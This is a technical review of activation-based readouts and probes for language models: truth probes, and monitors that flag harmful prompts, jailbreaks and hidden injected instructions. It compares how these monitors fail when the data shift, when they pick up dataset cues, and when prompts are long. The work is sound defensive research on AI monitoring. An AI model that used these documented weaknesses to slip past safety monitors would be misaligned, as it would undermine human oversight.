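A readout can classify statements well using information that the model doesn't use for its answers. When Tiwari and colleagues decomposed a truth readout, as described earlier, the component features most closely aligned with the readout's weights were mostly not the ones that drove the model's answers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also challenges the idea that a single direction is enough. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference in means had a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the first axis of a space of truth directions, and practically zero with the others. Those near-zero values are far smaller than chance would produce, so they are weak evidence of separate structure, because the method probably forces the directions to be nearly orthogonal.

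Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* by tracing which component features produced a readout's score and which produced the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only to a toxicity score lowered it from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. The separation was weaker for truth. Removing the features that mattered only to the truth score lowered it from 42 to 30 and changed the token in 25% of cases, while removing those that mattered to both the score and the token lowered the score to 3 and changed the token in 67% of cases. The truth score therefore seems to share more features with the output than the toxicity score does. However, a change in the token does not necessarily mean that the model's judgement about truth changed.

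The main reply to the objection comes from interventions on whole directions. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the readout's entire direction flipped the model's answer in 18.1% of cases, so the direction affects the answers. Removing just 16 features that ranked high both in the readout and in their effect on the answer was about two-thirds as effective. In a related test with 16 such features, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False". This is consistent with the direction supplying evidence for "true", and it means the intervention didn't make the model more honest.

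Removing the direction changed only 18.1% of answers, whereas adding one in Marks and Tegmark's experiments often moved the network most of the way toward the opposite answer. The experiments used different models and prompts, but they also test different things. Adding a direction tests whether the network responds to it, while removing it tests whether the network needs it. A network that holds the same information in several places could respond strongly to an added direction and still lose little when that direction is removed.

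Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that across 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding a difference-in-means direction changed the model's choices more reliably when the direction better separated examples with and without the behaviour. Good separation is therefore some evidence that adding a direction will change the model's choices, but it can't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

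Bajwa and Poesio's interventions show that the effect also depends on how one measures it. When they asked the model whether a conversation was high-stakes, a double-strength push along the difference in means moved its judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, and one along the logistic regression direction moved it by 0.32 times that gap. Neither push had much effect on the replies the model wrote to such conversations. For sycophancy, the two measures conflicted. A normal-strength push along the difference in means made the model less likely to judge a reply sycophantic, but it raised the sycophancy of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.4 on a ten-point scale and made them much less coherent.

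A subspace that controls a model's answer doesn't necessarily give a good readout of whether that answer is right. Campos and colleagues used interventions to find six-dimensional subspaces that determine whether a model calls a program correct. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping this part of the activation between two inputs produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language changed, a readout of the same subspace predicted whether the verdict was right barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52 to 0.58). In Qwen3-Coder, a subspace found the same way gave the most robust readout, with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for logistic regression on the full activation.

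## Harmful prompts scored by three readouts

Most of the comparisons on true and false statements left out nearest neighbours. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park applied all three kinds of readout to the same activations to tell harmful prompts from safe ones before the model replies. They conclude that fitted boundaries are more accurate on familiar data and that class means are more stable when the data change. Their results support the accuracy claim well, but the stability claim depends heavily on one benchmark.

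### Nine models and seven benchmarks

The models were three sizes each of Llama (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 14 billion), all trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from seven public benchmarks. XSTest pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with dangerous ones. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's safety training. JBB-Behaviors and DoNotAnswer centre on requests that a model should refuse. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF come from collections of human judgements about safety, and ToxicChat consists of real queries to an open-source chatbot. Before comparing methods, Sim and Park chose BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat as the hard benchmarks.

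The study computed the centroid, neighbour and linear margins defined earlier at every layer. The neighbour margin used eight neighbours per class, and the linear margin used a logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights. A second, small classifier then turned each readout's trajectory into one score per prompt, so the results compare whole trajectories rather than single layers.

Only the linear readout used rescaled coordinates. Rescaling alone made class means almost optimal in the two-Gaussian example, so some of the gap between the centroid and linear readouts may come from rescaling rather than fitting.

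Sim and Park ran two tests. In one, they fitted the readouts on 70% of the prompts from all seven benchmarks and tested them on the other 30%, with three random splits. The test sets held about 870 prompts each, which implies about 2,900 prompts in total. In the other, they fitted the readouts on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, leaving out each in turn.

### The order changes on the hard benchmarks

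The first four columns of numbers are AUROCs, averaged over the nine models. "Familiar" means new prompts from benchmarks used to fit the readouts. The last column is the share of harmful prompts detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Readouts | All seven, familiar | Hard three, familiar | All seven, held out | Hard three, held out | Detected, hard three held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
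| Neighbours | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| Centroid and neighbours | 0.941 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.773 | 15.8% |
| Centroid and linear | 0.951 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.829 | 34.6% |
| Neighbours and linear | 0.955 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.824 | 31.2% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

On familiar benchmarks, the linear readout was the best single readout and the centroid readout was clearly the worst. When the hard benchmarks were held out, the centroid readout had the highest AUROC on them and detected more harmful prompts than the other two, but it still missed more than 60% of the harmful prompts.

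The results on the three hard benchmarks are the best evidence that class means are stable. Leaving a benchmark out of the fitting data lowered the AUROC by 0.056 for the linear readout and 0.069 for the neighbour readout, but the centroid readout's AUROC stayed the same. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the figure for familiar benchmarks pools the prompts of all three, while the figure for held-out benchmarks averages three separate AUROCs.

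The pattern doesn't hold across all the held-out benchmarks. On the four outside the hard three, the neighbour readout was the best, with an average of about 0.938, followed by the linear readout at about 0.925 and the centroid readout, again the worst, at about 0.902. These figures follow from the averages for all seven benchmarks and for the hard three.

Combining the centroid and neighbour readouts gave an AUROC of 0.773 on the hard held-out benchmarks, lower than either achieved alone. This is probably because the second classifier learns how much weight to give each readout from familiar prompts, and the neighbour readout is far more reliable on those prompts than on a new benchmark.

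Self-matches could make this worse, because the second classifier would learn from neighbour margins that are too good. Sim and Park don't say whether they excluded self-matches.

### What the separation ratio measures

To explain the reversal, Sim and Park measured how far apart each readout keeps the two classes. For a set of prompts $B$ and layer $\ell$, the separation is

$$S_\ell(B) = \frac{\left|\,\bar m_\ell^{\,\text{safe}}(B) - \bar m_\ell^{\,\text{harmful}}(B)\,\right|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\ell^{\text{safe}}(B) + \mathrm{Var}_\ell^{\text{harmful}}(B)}},$$

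where $\bar m$ is the average margin of a class and Var is the variance of its margins. They averaged this over the last third of the layers and divided the value for the held-out benchmark by the value for the six training benchmarks. A ratio of 1 means that the classes are as far apart on the new benchmark as on the training data.

If the margins in each class are Gaussian, the separation $S$ determines the AUROC, which is the probability that a random safe margin and a random harmful one are in the right order. The difference between the two margins is then also Gaussian. Its mean is the gap between the class averages, and its variance is the sum of the class variances. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(S)$, provided the averages are in the right order. A separation of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84, and one of 2.7 to 0.997.

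| Held out | Readout | Training separation | Held-out separation | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Difference in means | 1.035 | 1.168 | 1.19 |
| All seven | Centroid | 1.018 | 1.172 | 1.21 |
| All seven | Linear | 2.703 | 1.172 | 0.43 |
| Hard three | Difference in means | 1.064 | 0.951 | 0.92 |
| Hard three | Centroid | 1.049 | 0.957 | 0.95 |
| Hard three | Linear | 2.802 | 0.852 | 0.31 |

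The ratios make the linear readout look much more fragile than it was. Every readout in the table had a separation of about 1.17 over all seven held-out benchmarks. The linear readout's ratio is low because its separation on the training data is high.

That training separation of 2.7 was also measured on the prompts used to fit the readout. Activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, which is more than the number of prompts in the collection. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear boundary could fit almost any labelling of those prompts. The penalty on the weights limits this, but the training separation is still a poor baseline.

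New prompts from familiar benchmarks are a fairer baseline, and another of Sim and Park's tables gives the linear readout's separation for them. That table averages the two variances instead of adding them. Dividing its values by $\sqrt2$ to correct for this gives 1.54 for all seven benchmarks and 1.07 for the hard three. On the hard three, separation therefore falls from 1.07 to 0.85, a loss of 20%, whereas the published ratio of 0.31 suggests a loss of 69%.

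Class means still separate the classes better on the hard held-out benchmarks, at 0.957 against 0.852. Under the Gaussian assumption, these separations correspond to AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.80. The advantage is real but modest, similar in size to the one in the readout comparison.

The table has no row for neighbours, so it doesn't show why they lost the most. The absolute value in the formula is also a weakness, because a readout that ranked most harmful prompts as safer than the safe ones would be scored as separating them well.

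### ToxicChat decides the comparison

Two related methods have results for each held-out benchmark. Both score every layer and combine the scores with a logistic regression, but one scores each layer by difference in means and the other by a fitted linear boundary. On familiar data, the fitted boundary reached an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for difference in means.

| Held-out benchmark | Difference in means | Linear | Difference |
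|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (hard) | 0.733 | 0.767 | −0.034 |
| ToxicChat (hard) | 0.877 | 0.799 | +0.078 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (hard) | 0.906 | 0.900 | +0.006 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 | +0.066 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 | −0.011 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 | −0.045 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 | −0.065 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.000 |

Difference in means did better than the linear version on three benchmarks and worse on four. On the three hard benchmarks, it averaged 0.839 and the linear version 0.822, but this lead depends on ToxicChat. On the other two, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the linear version averaged 0.834 and difference in means 0.820.

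Difference in means won on ToxicChat in all nine models, by 0.043 to 0.135, and on JBB-Behaviors in all nine as well. Someone building a monitor for a chatbot might reasonably care most about ToxicChat, since its prompts are real user queries. But the linear version won on DoNotAnswer in all nine models and on BeaverTails in eight. Which readout works better depends on what changes in the data, as in the two-Gaussian example.

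The hard held-out averages cover 27 combinations of model and benchmark, but these are not independent because every model was tested on the same prompts from three benchmarks. Each hard benchmark had only about 450 prompts. If half of them were safe, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would depend on about 11 safe prompts, so the detection rates are less certain than the AUROCs.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

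*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a much larger study, explains why fitted boundaries do so well on familiar benchmarks. It uses 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Of the prompts, 47% are malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the results of software tools.

Fomin fitted a logistic regression to the activations at one layer and tested it in two ways. Cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each after fitting on the other four, so the fitting and test data both include prompts from every dataset. The stricter test leaves out one whole dataset at a time and tests on that dataset.

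| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Held-out dataset AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The held-out figures may be slightly too high, since Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by accuracy on the held-out datasets. They also don't show some large differences. In InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious tool results, the readout detected 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

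Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a readout that can identify the dataset can also predict the label. A linear readout of the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on held-out datasets, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points when the held-out dataset was one of five that mix both classes.

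Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, and accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made practically no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. If the first 16 directions only identified the dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets should have risen or stayed the same, so they seem to overlap with the directions that indicate harm. The best of the seven remedies Fomin tested improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

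In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether readouts rely on cues other than harmfulness. They trained support vector machines on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, and these readouts were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same pair. A language model then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The readouts still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. After a further rewrite removed the typical phrasing of the harmful dataset, the readouts labelled 83% to 100% of the prompts correctly. They also labelled 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest as harmful, which suggests that they respond to individual words as well as phrasing.

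Other fitted readouts made the same mistake. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network each had 99.0% accuracy on familiar prompts but only about 23% to 30% on the altered ones. The choice of layer made little difference, since readouts of the first, middle and last layers all failed on a new harmful dataset.

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the readouts fail to use that knowledge. A model may instead work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, in which case the activations from the prompt alone may not contain a clear answer.

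Wang and colleagues didn't test class means, but class means have no built-in protection against the problem. If nearly all harmful prompts in the fitting data share a way of phrasing requests, the difference between the class means includes that phrasing. Class means can avoid overweighting a cue that varies little, but they can't separate a cue for harm from a cue for the dataset when the two always occur together.

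### Class means corrected for covariance

Sim and Park's centroid readout uses Euclidean distance. Two other studies of harmful prompts used Mahalanobis distance, which, like the optimal rule for the two Gaussians, corrects for the within-class covariance.

Fomin compared such a readout with logistic regression on held-out datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was more accurate overall, at 81.8% against 76.0%, which seems to contradict Sim and Park. The results for individual datasets are more mixed:

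| Held-out dataset | Prompts | Logistic regression | Class means with covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (hidden instructions) | 15,000 | 63.1% | 32.0% |
| LLMail (hidden instructions) | 9,998 | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 10,114 | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 10,000 | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 400 | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 520 | 90.8% | 94.4% |
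| Enron (ordinary emails) | 10,000 | 82.6% | 92.7% |

Class means did better on nine of the 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18 for this test). They scored lower overall because of BIPIA and LLMail, which contain about a quarter of all the prompts. On the other 15 datasets together, class means were ahead by about 2.9 points. Fomin suggests that finding an instruction hidden in other text requires a learned boundary.

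The threshold may also explain part of the difference. Class means raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets, so they may have been less likely to label any prompt malicious, harmful or not. Thresholds transferred badly for logistic regression as well. The best threshold on its predicted probability ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA to 0.73 for Jayavibhav, but the table's accuracies all use 0.5. Because Fomin compares the two readouts by accuracy alone, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the threshold and how much from the ranking of the prompts.

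The token position affected accuracy as much as the choice of readout. When Fomin took the activation a few tokens later, after the markers that open the model's reply, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail and rose from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench.

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, report better results for class means. They fitted their readouts on WildGuardMix and tested them on its test set and seven other datasets, including ToxicChat, XSTest and WildJailbreak. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The class-means columns show results using only the last layer, and the final column shows results for an earlier activation-based detector that they ran for comparison.

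| Model | Class means, Euclidean | Class means, Mahalanobis | Earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.2 | 86.3 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.6 | 89.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 |

Correcting for covariance improved the score by 6 to 10 points in every model, even though most of the test datasets were not used to fit the readout. Marks and Tegmark's advice to use this correction only on data from the same distribution therefore looks too cautious for harmful prompts. With the correction, the class-mean readout scored higher than the earlier detector in three of the four models and almost the same in the fourth.

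The findings of Chrabąszcz and colleagues and those of Fomin may be compatible, because their collections differ and the hidden instructions that caused most of the trouble in Fomin's test play little part in the benchmarks of Chrabąszcz and colleagues. Sim and Park didn't include a covariance correction, so their centroid results probably understate how well class means can perform on familiar data. No one has tested whether the corrected version would be as stable on ToxicChat as the plain version.

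### Why the neighbours lose most

Fomin's measurements suggest why the nearest-neighbour readout did so badly on the hard held-out benchmarks. Activations of prompts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.751, compared with 0.662 for prompts from different datasets. On a familiar benchmark, many of a prompt's nearest neighbours will therefore come from that benchmark, where the labels follow the same rules. A prompt from a held-out benchmark has no such neighbours, so the readout has to use prompts from whichever benchmark is most similar, perhaps only in style or length.

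A neighbour readout can fall close to chance when prompts are much longer than its stored examples. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a detector that stores 50 allowed and 50 disallowed prompts. At each of nine layers, it takes a vote among the 13 stored prompts nearest to the new one, giving closer prompts more weight. With stored prompts of at most 256 tokens, its average AUROC over two models was 0.742 on prompts in the same length range and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

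Replacing the stored prompts with longer ones raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.722, so most of the loss came from the mismatch in length. Ronchetti then read the activation at every 256th token instead of only at the end, and averaged the two highest scores. This raised the AUROC to 0.828, which suggests the final token's activation had diluted harmful content from earlier in the text.

A neighbour readout is easy to repair in such a case, because you can add suitable examples without refitting anything. But the repair requires knowing what has changed and having labelled examples of it, which the held-out test deliberately rules out.

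### Limits of the comparison

Sim and Park tested only single prompts, so their results don't cover conversations in which harm develops over several turns. Ronchetti's results also suggest that a readout fitted on short prompts may fail on long ones.

The benchmarks use binary labels but set different thresholds for what counts as harmful. Some errors on a held-out benchmark may therefore reflect a different definition of harm, which no readout could infer from the other six.

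The three random splits only show how much the results on familiar benchmarks vary with the choice of prompts. The choice of benchmarks is a larger source of uncertainty for the held-out results, since leaving out ToxicChat alone would reverse the ranking of difference in means and the linear version on the hard set.

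## Combining the layers into one decision

Once every layer has a margin, a monitor must still produce a single answer. It can use the margin from one layer, or feed all the margins to a second classifier (stacking). It can also reduce the margins to a few summary values, such as the lowest one, or drop them and model how the activation changes from layer to layer. Sim and Park tried all of these methods on the same harmful and safe prompts. The detection rates are for familiar benchmarks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

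| Method | AUROC, familiar | Detected, familiar | AUROC, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, linear | 0.941 | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| Stacked difference in means | 0.911 | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Stacked linear margins | 0.954 | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Summaries of three readouts | 0.955 | 75.0% | 0.898 |
| Movement between layers | 0.945 | 69.4% | 0.897 |

Stacking the linear margins raises the AUROC over the best single layer by only 0.013 on familiar benchmarks, but by 0.047 on held-out ones. Using many layers doesn't make up for a weak readout on familiar data, since the stacked difference in means did worse there than one well-chosen linear probe.

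### Choosing one layer

The best layer varies with the data. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, fitted linear probes at each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B to tell right answers from wrong ones, then averaged each probe's accuracy over nine sets of questions. Probes fitted on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, scored 56.0% one layer before the last and 69.2% at the best layer, 14 before the last. For ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, the best layer was 12 before the last.

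Testing more layers also raises the chance that one scores well by luck. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 measurements would average about 0.84. Correlated errors shrink the effect, but picking the layer on the test data still inflates the reported score.

Sim and Park avoided this by choosing the layer on part of the training data. When they held out a benchmark, they chose the layer using only the other six, and the choice sometimes transferred badly. On WildJailbreak, the chosen layer of Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.905 for the stacked linear margins.

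Another safeguard is to choose the layer using a different label from the one being tested. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's activations show how its mathematical reasoning went wrong. They chose their two layers by how well a probe predicted whether the final answer was right, without using the type of failure.

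### Stacking the margins

The usual second classifier is a logistic regression with one weight $v_\ell$ per layer and a bias $c$:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v_\ell\, m_\ell + c\Big).$$

The gain is modest partly because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, since each layer of a transformer only adds to the running vector. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and any two margins have a correlation of $\rho$ within a class. Averaging the margins multiplies the variance by $\rho + (1-\rho)/32$. With $\rho = 0.9$ this factor is 0.903, and under the Gaussian assumption used earlier the AUROC would rise only from 0.941 to 0.950, whereas independent margins would raise it to almost 1.

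Correlation also makes the weights hard to interpret. Two nearly identical layers might receive weights of 5 and −4, and

$$5m_1 - 4m_2 = m_1 - 4(m_2 - m_1),$$

so the score depends heavily on a small difference between them. If new data raise $m_2$ alone by 0.5, the score falls by 2. The negative weight doesn't mean that the second layer's evidence points the other way. A penalty on the weights discourages such pairs, but then the margins need a common spread first, because the penalty weighs more heavily on layers whose margins are small numbers.

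Stacking was used on image networks well before the current work on prompts. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to detect images unlike a network's training data. The method measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean after each block of a ResNet, then combined the distances with a logistic regression. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distances from a single layer separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, and combining all layers raised this to 0.984. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the share of house numbers detected rose from 55% to 91%.

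The method needs examples of the unusual images to set the weights. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 of them, and also tried adversarial images as a substitute. With the substitute, a network trained on CIFAR-100 detected 42% of house numbers instead of 92%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 dropped only from 97.1% to 95.5% on a different set of photographs. The substitute also affected another setting, so the weights may not be the only cause. Still, a stack tuned to one kind of unusual image can do badly on another.

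### Layer scores as a curve

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the need for unusual examples by comparing a new image's scores with the average scores of the training images. At each layer they project the activation onto the class means, giving more weight to the classes that the network considers likely. They then divide by the highest value that any training image has at that layer, which puts the layers on a common scale but lets one extreme image set it. If $u_\ell$ is the rescaled score and $\bar u_\ell$ its training average, the final score is

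$$s = \sum_\ell u_\ell\, \bar u_\ell,$$

and a low value marks the image as unusual.

Dadalto and colleagues' formula doesn't use the order of the layers, although they describe the scores as a curve over depth and argue that their sequence matters. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every image would leave all the final scores unchanged. The method is a stack whose weights come from the training average.

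Combining layers does help, at least on some networks. With DenseNet-121, an image classifier, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.924 over four collections of unusual images, compared with 0.905 for the layer just before the output. Four general-purpose anomaly detectors, applied to the same layer scores, did worse than that single layer, at 0.801 to 0.870. Such detectors did better on text. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) covers more than 186 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The last layer was rarely the best, and anomaly detectors that combined all layers came close to the best single layer chosen with hindsight.

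### Level, change and shape

Sim and Park reduced each trajectory to 13 numbers in three groups to find out which aspect of it carries the information. Level summaries describe where the margins lie, change summaries describe how far they move towards "harmful", and shape summaries describe the path they take.

For example, the trajectory (0.5, −0.2, −0.8, −0.6), where positive margins mean "safe", changes by −0.7, −0.6 and +0.2 between layers. Under Sim and Park's rule, the "last third" of four layers is layers 3 and 4.

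| Group | Summary | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Final margin | −0.6 |
| Level | Lowest margin | −0.8 |
| Level | Sum of the amounts below zero | 1.6 |
| Level | Share of layers below zero | 75% |
| Level | Average change from first to last layer | −0.37 |
| Level | Lowest margin in the last third | −0.8 |
| Level | Share of the last third below zero | 100% |
| Change | Total downward movement | 1.3 |
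| Change | Downward movement within the last third | 0 |
| Shape | First layer below zero | 2 |
| Shape | Standard deviation of the changes | 0.40 |
| Shape | Total movement in either direction | 1.5 |
| Shape | Net movement ÷ total movement | 0.73 |

The centroid, neighbour and linear trajectories each supply 13 such numbers, and a logistic regression combines the 39. Sim and Park then removed groups of these numbers to see what each group contributed. "Hard three" refers to the benchmarks described in the previous section, and the table's last column again shows results at a 5% false-alarm rate.

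| Summaries | Number | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, all held out | AUROC, hard three held out | Detected, hard three held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 21 | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.8% |
| Change | 6 | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.781 | 27.2% |
| Shape | 12 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.690 | 16.7% |
| Level and change | 27 | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.823 | 30.4% |
| All | 39 | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

Level summaries alone perform almost as well as the full set on both familiar and new data. Adding change summaries raises detection on the hard held-out benchmarks by 0.6 percentage points, but adding shape summaries as well lowers it again.

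The same pattern appears in individual decisions. Across nine models and three random splits, moving from the level summaries to the full set corrected 108 of 23,481 predictions on familiar benchmarks and made 62 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 0.2%. Sim and Park attribute the corrections to the change summaries, but the full set also adds the shape summaries, so the count doesn't separate their effects.

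In the late layers, the linear margin separates safe from harmful prompts about 20 times as well as its change from one layer to the next does. Under the Gaussian assumption, the margin has an AUROC of about 0.94, and a single change has an AUROC of only about 0.53. The change summaries still reach 0.900 because they add up many small changes.

That addition is also why the ablation can't fully separate position from movement. The first margin and the changes together determine every later margin, so a large total change usually means a low final level. The level group also includes the average change. The ablation does show that these particular measures of movement add almost nothing once a simple classifier has the level summaries.

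Several of the summaries can be distorted by differences in scale between layers. If the second layer in the example used units ten times smaller, its margin would become −2. The lowest margin would be −2 instead of −0.8 and would come from a different layer, and the total downward movement would rise from 1.3 to 2.5. The share of layers below zero would stay at 75%, because it depends only on signs. Sim and Park rescale the 39 summaries before combining them, but by then the differences in scale have already affected the summaries, and they describe no rescaling of the centroid margins between layers. Dividing each layer's margins by their standard deviation on the training data would be a simple remedy.

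### Movement between layers

The margin's movement is only a small part of the activation's movement. An activation can move a long way parallel to a readout's boundary without changing the margin at all. Damirchi and colleagues therefore work with the full displacement at each token $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}.$$

One method adds a candidate answer to a question and runs both through the model. An LSTM then reads the displacements in order, covering all layers of one token before moving to the next, and estimates the probability that the answer is right.

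They argue that subtracting neighbouring layers removes fixed information about the words and leaves the model's processing. But a token's displacements up to layer $\ell$ sum to $h_{t,\ell} - h_{t,0}$, so the sequence lacks only the token's starting vector. It still contains any information about the words that later layers write into the activation.

With Llama-3.1-8B, they trained the LSTM on one dataset at a time and tested it on eight others. For all eight training sets, its average accuracy was higher than that of a linear probe of the middle layer, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. The choice of layer hardly explains this, since they tried other layers for three of the training sets and the best layer would have improved the probe by only 0.9 to 2.1 points.

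Much of the gain comes from one test set, StoryCloze, where the task is to recognise the right ending of a short story. The LSTM was ahead there by an average of 23.7 points. Without StoryCloze, the average gain over all training sets drops from 5.7 to 3.2 points. The LSTM also had some large losses. For example, after training on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, it got 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 72.2% for the linear probe. The gains were larger for Qwen2.5-14B, at 8.9 to 16.7 points on its four datasets. Without StoryCloze, they were still 7.8 and 10.3 points for the two training sets with complete figures.

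Damirchi and colleagues varied the classifier's input to find the source of the improvement. The table gives the average accuracy on datasets not used for training.

| Input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, linear probe | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
| Displacements, all tokens, middle layer only | 70.4% | 70.8% | – |
| Displacements, last token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% | – |
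| Displacements, all tokens and layers, order ignored | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Displacements, all tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Raw activations, all tokens and layers | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |

Using all the layers clearly helps, and so does reading them in order. The evidence that displacements themselves help is weak, because the same LSTM did better on raw activations for two of the three training sets. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the exception, OpenBookQA, to the relevant fact supplied with each question, which the LSTM may be able to exploit when it reads raw activations. In a separate test on toxic text, displacements transferred better to a new dataset in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse in the fourth, by 1.2 points.

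They also tried replacing the trained sequence model with single numbers, such as the length of the displacement or the angle between successive displacements. Length was the most useful, but none of these measures identified correct answers consistently across datasets.

Sim and Park's comparison includes an adapted version of this movement method. The adaptation reads only the last token of the prompt, and its LSTM has one layer and the same settings for every model. It may have been at a disadvantage, since in the table above the original scored 5.6 points lower with one training set and 0.3 lower with the other when restricted to the last token. On held-out data, it still beat the stacked linear margins on five of seven benchmarks. The advantage could come from using movement or just from having a more flexible classifier, and testing an LSTM on raw activations would have helped to tell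 which.

The original uses an LSTM with 4.76 million parameters, which adds about 16% to the running time of the 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the classifier on the 39 summaries has 40 parameters. There is therefore little reason to start with the LSTM when building a monitor that reads only the prompt.

### Change during a model's reasoning

Activations also change along the text, while a model works through a problem. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use this change to judge whether a solution is right. At every layer, they subtract the activation at the start of the model's written reasoning from the activation at the end. They average these differences over 10,000 correct solutions and over 10,000 incorrect ones, which gives a success centroid and a failure centroid at each layer. A new solution with differences $\Delta_\ell$ has the distance

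$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta_\ell - V_\ell \rVert$$

from a set of centroids $V_\ell$, and the method chooses the closer set. This is the centroid readout again, with layers combined by a plain average. Since nothing rescales the layers, those with the largest activations have the most influence.

All attempts at the same problem have the same starting activation, so subtracting it can't directly help tell them apart. The subtraction removes an offset that differs between problems, which makes new problems comparable with the stored ones. The method doesn't measure movement from one layer to the next, so its success isn't evidence for the displacement approach.

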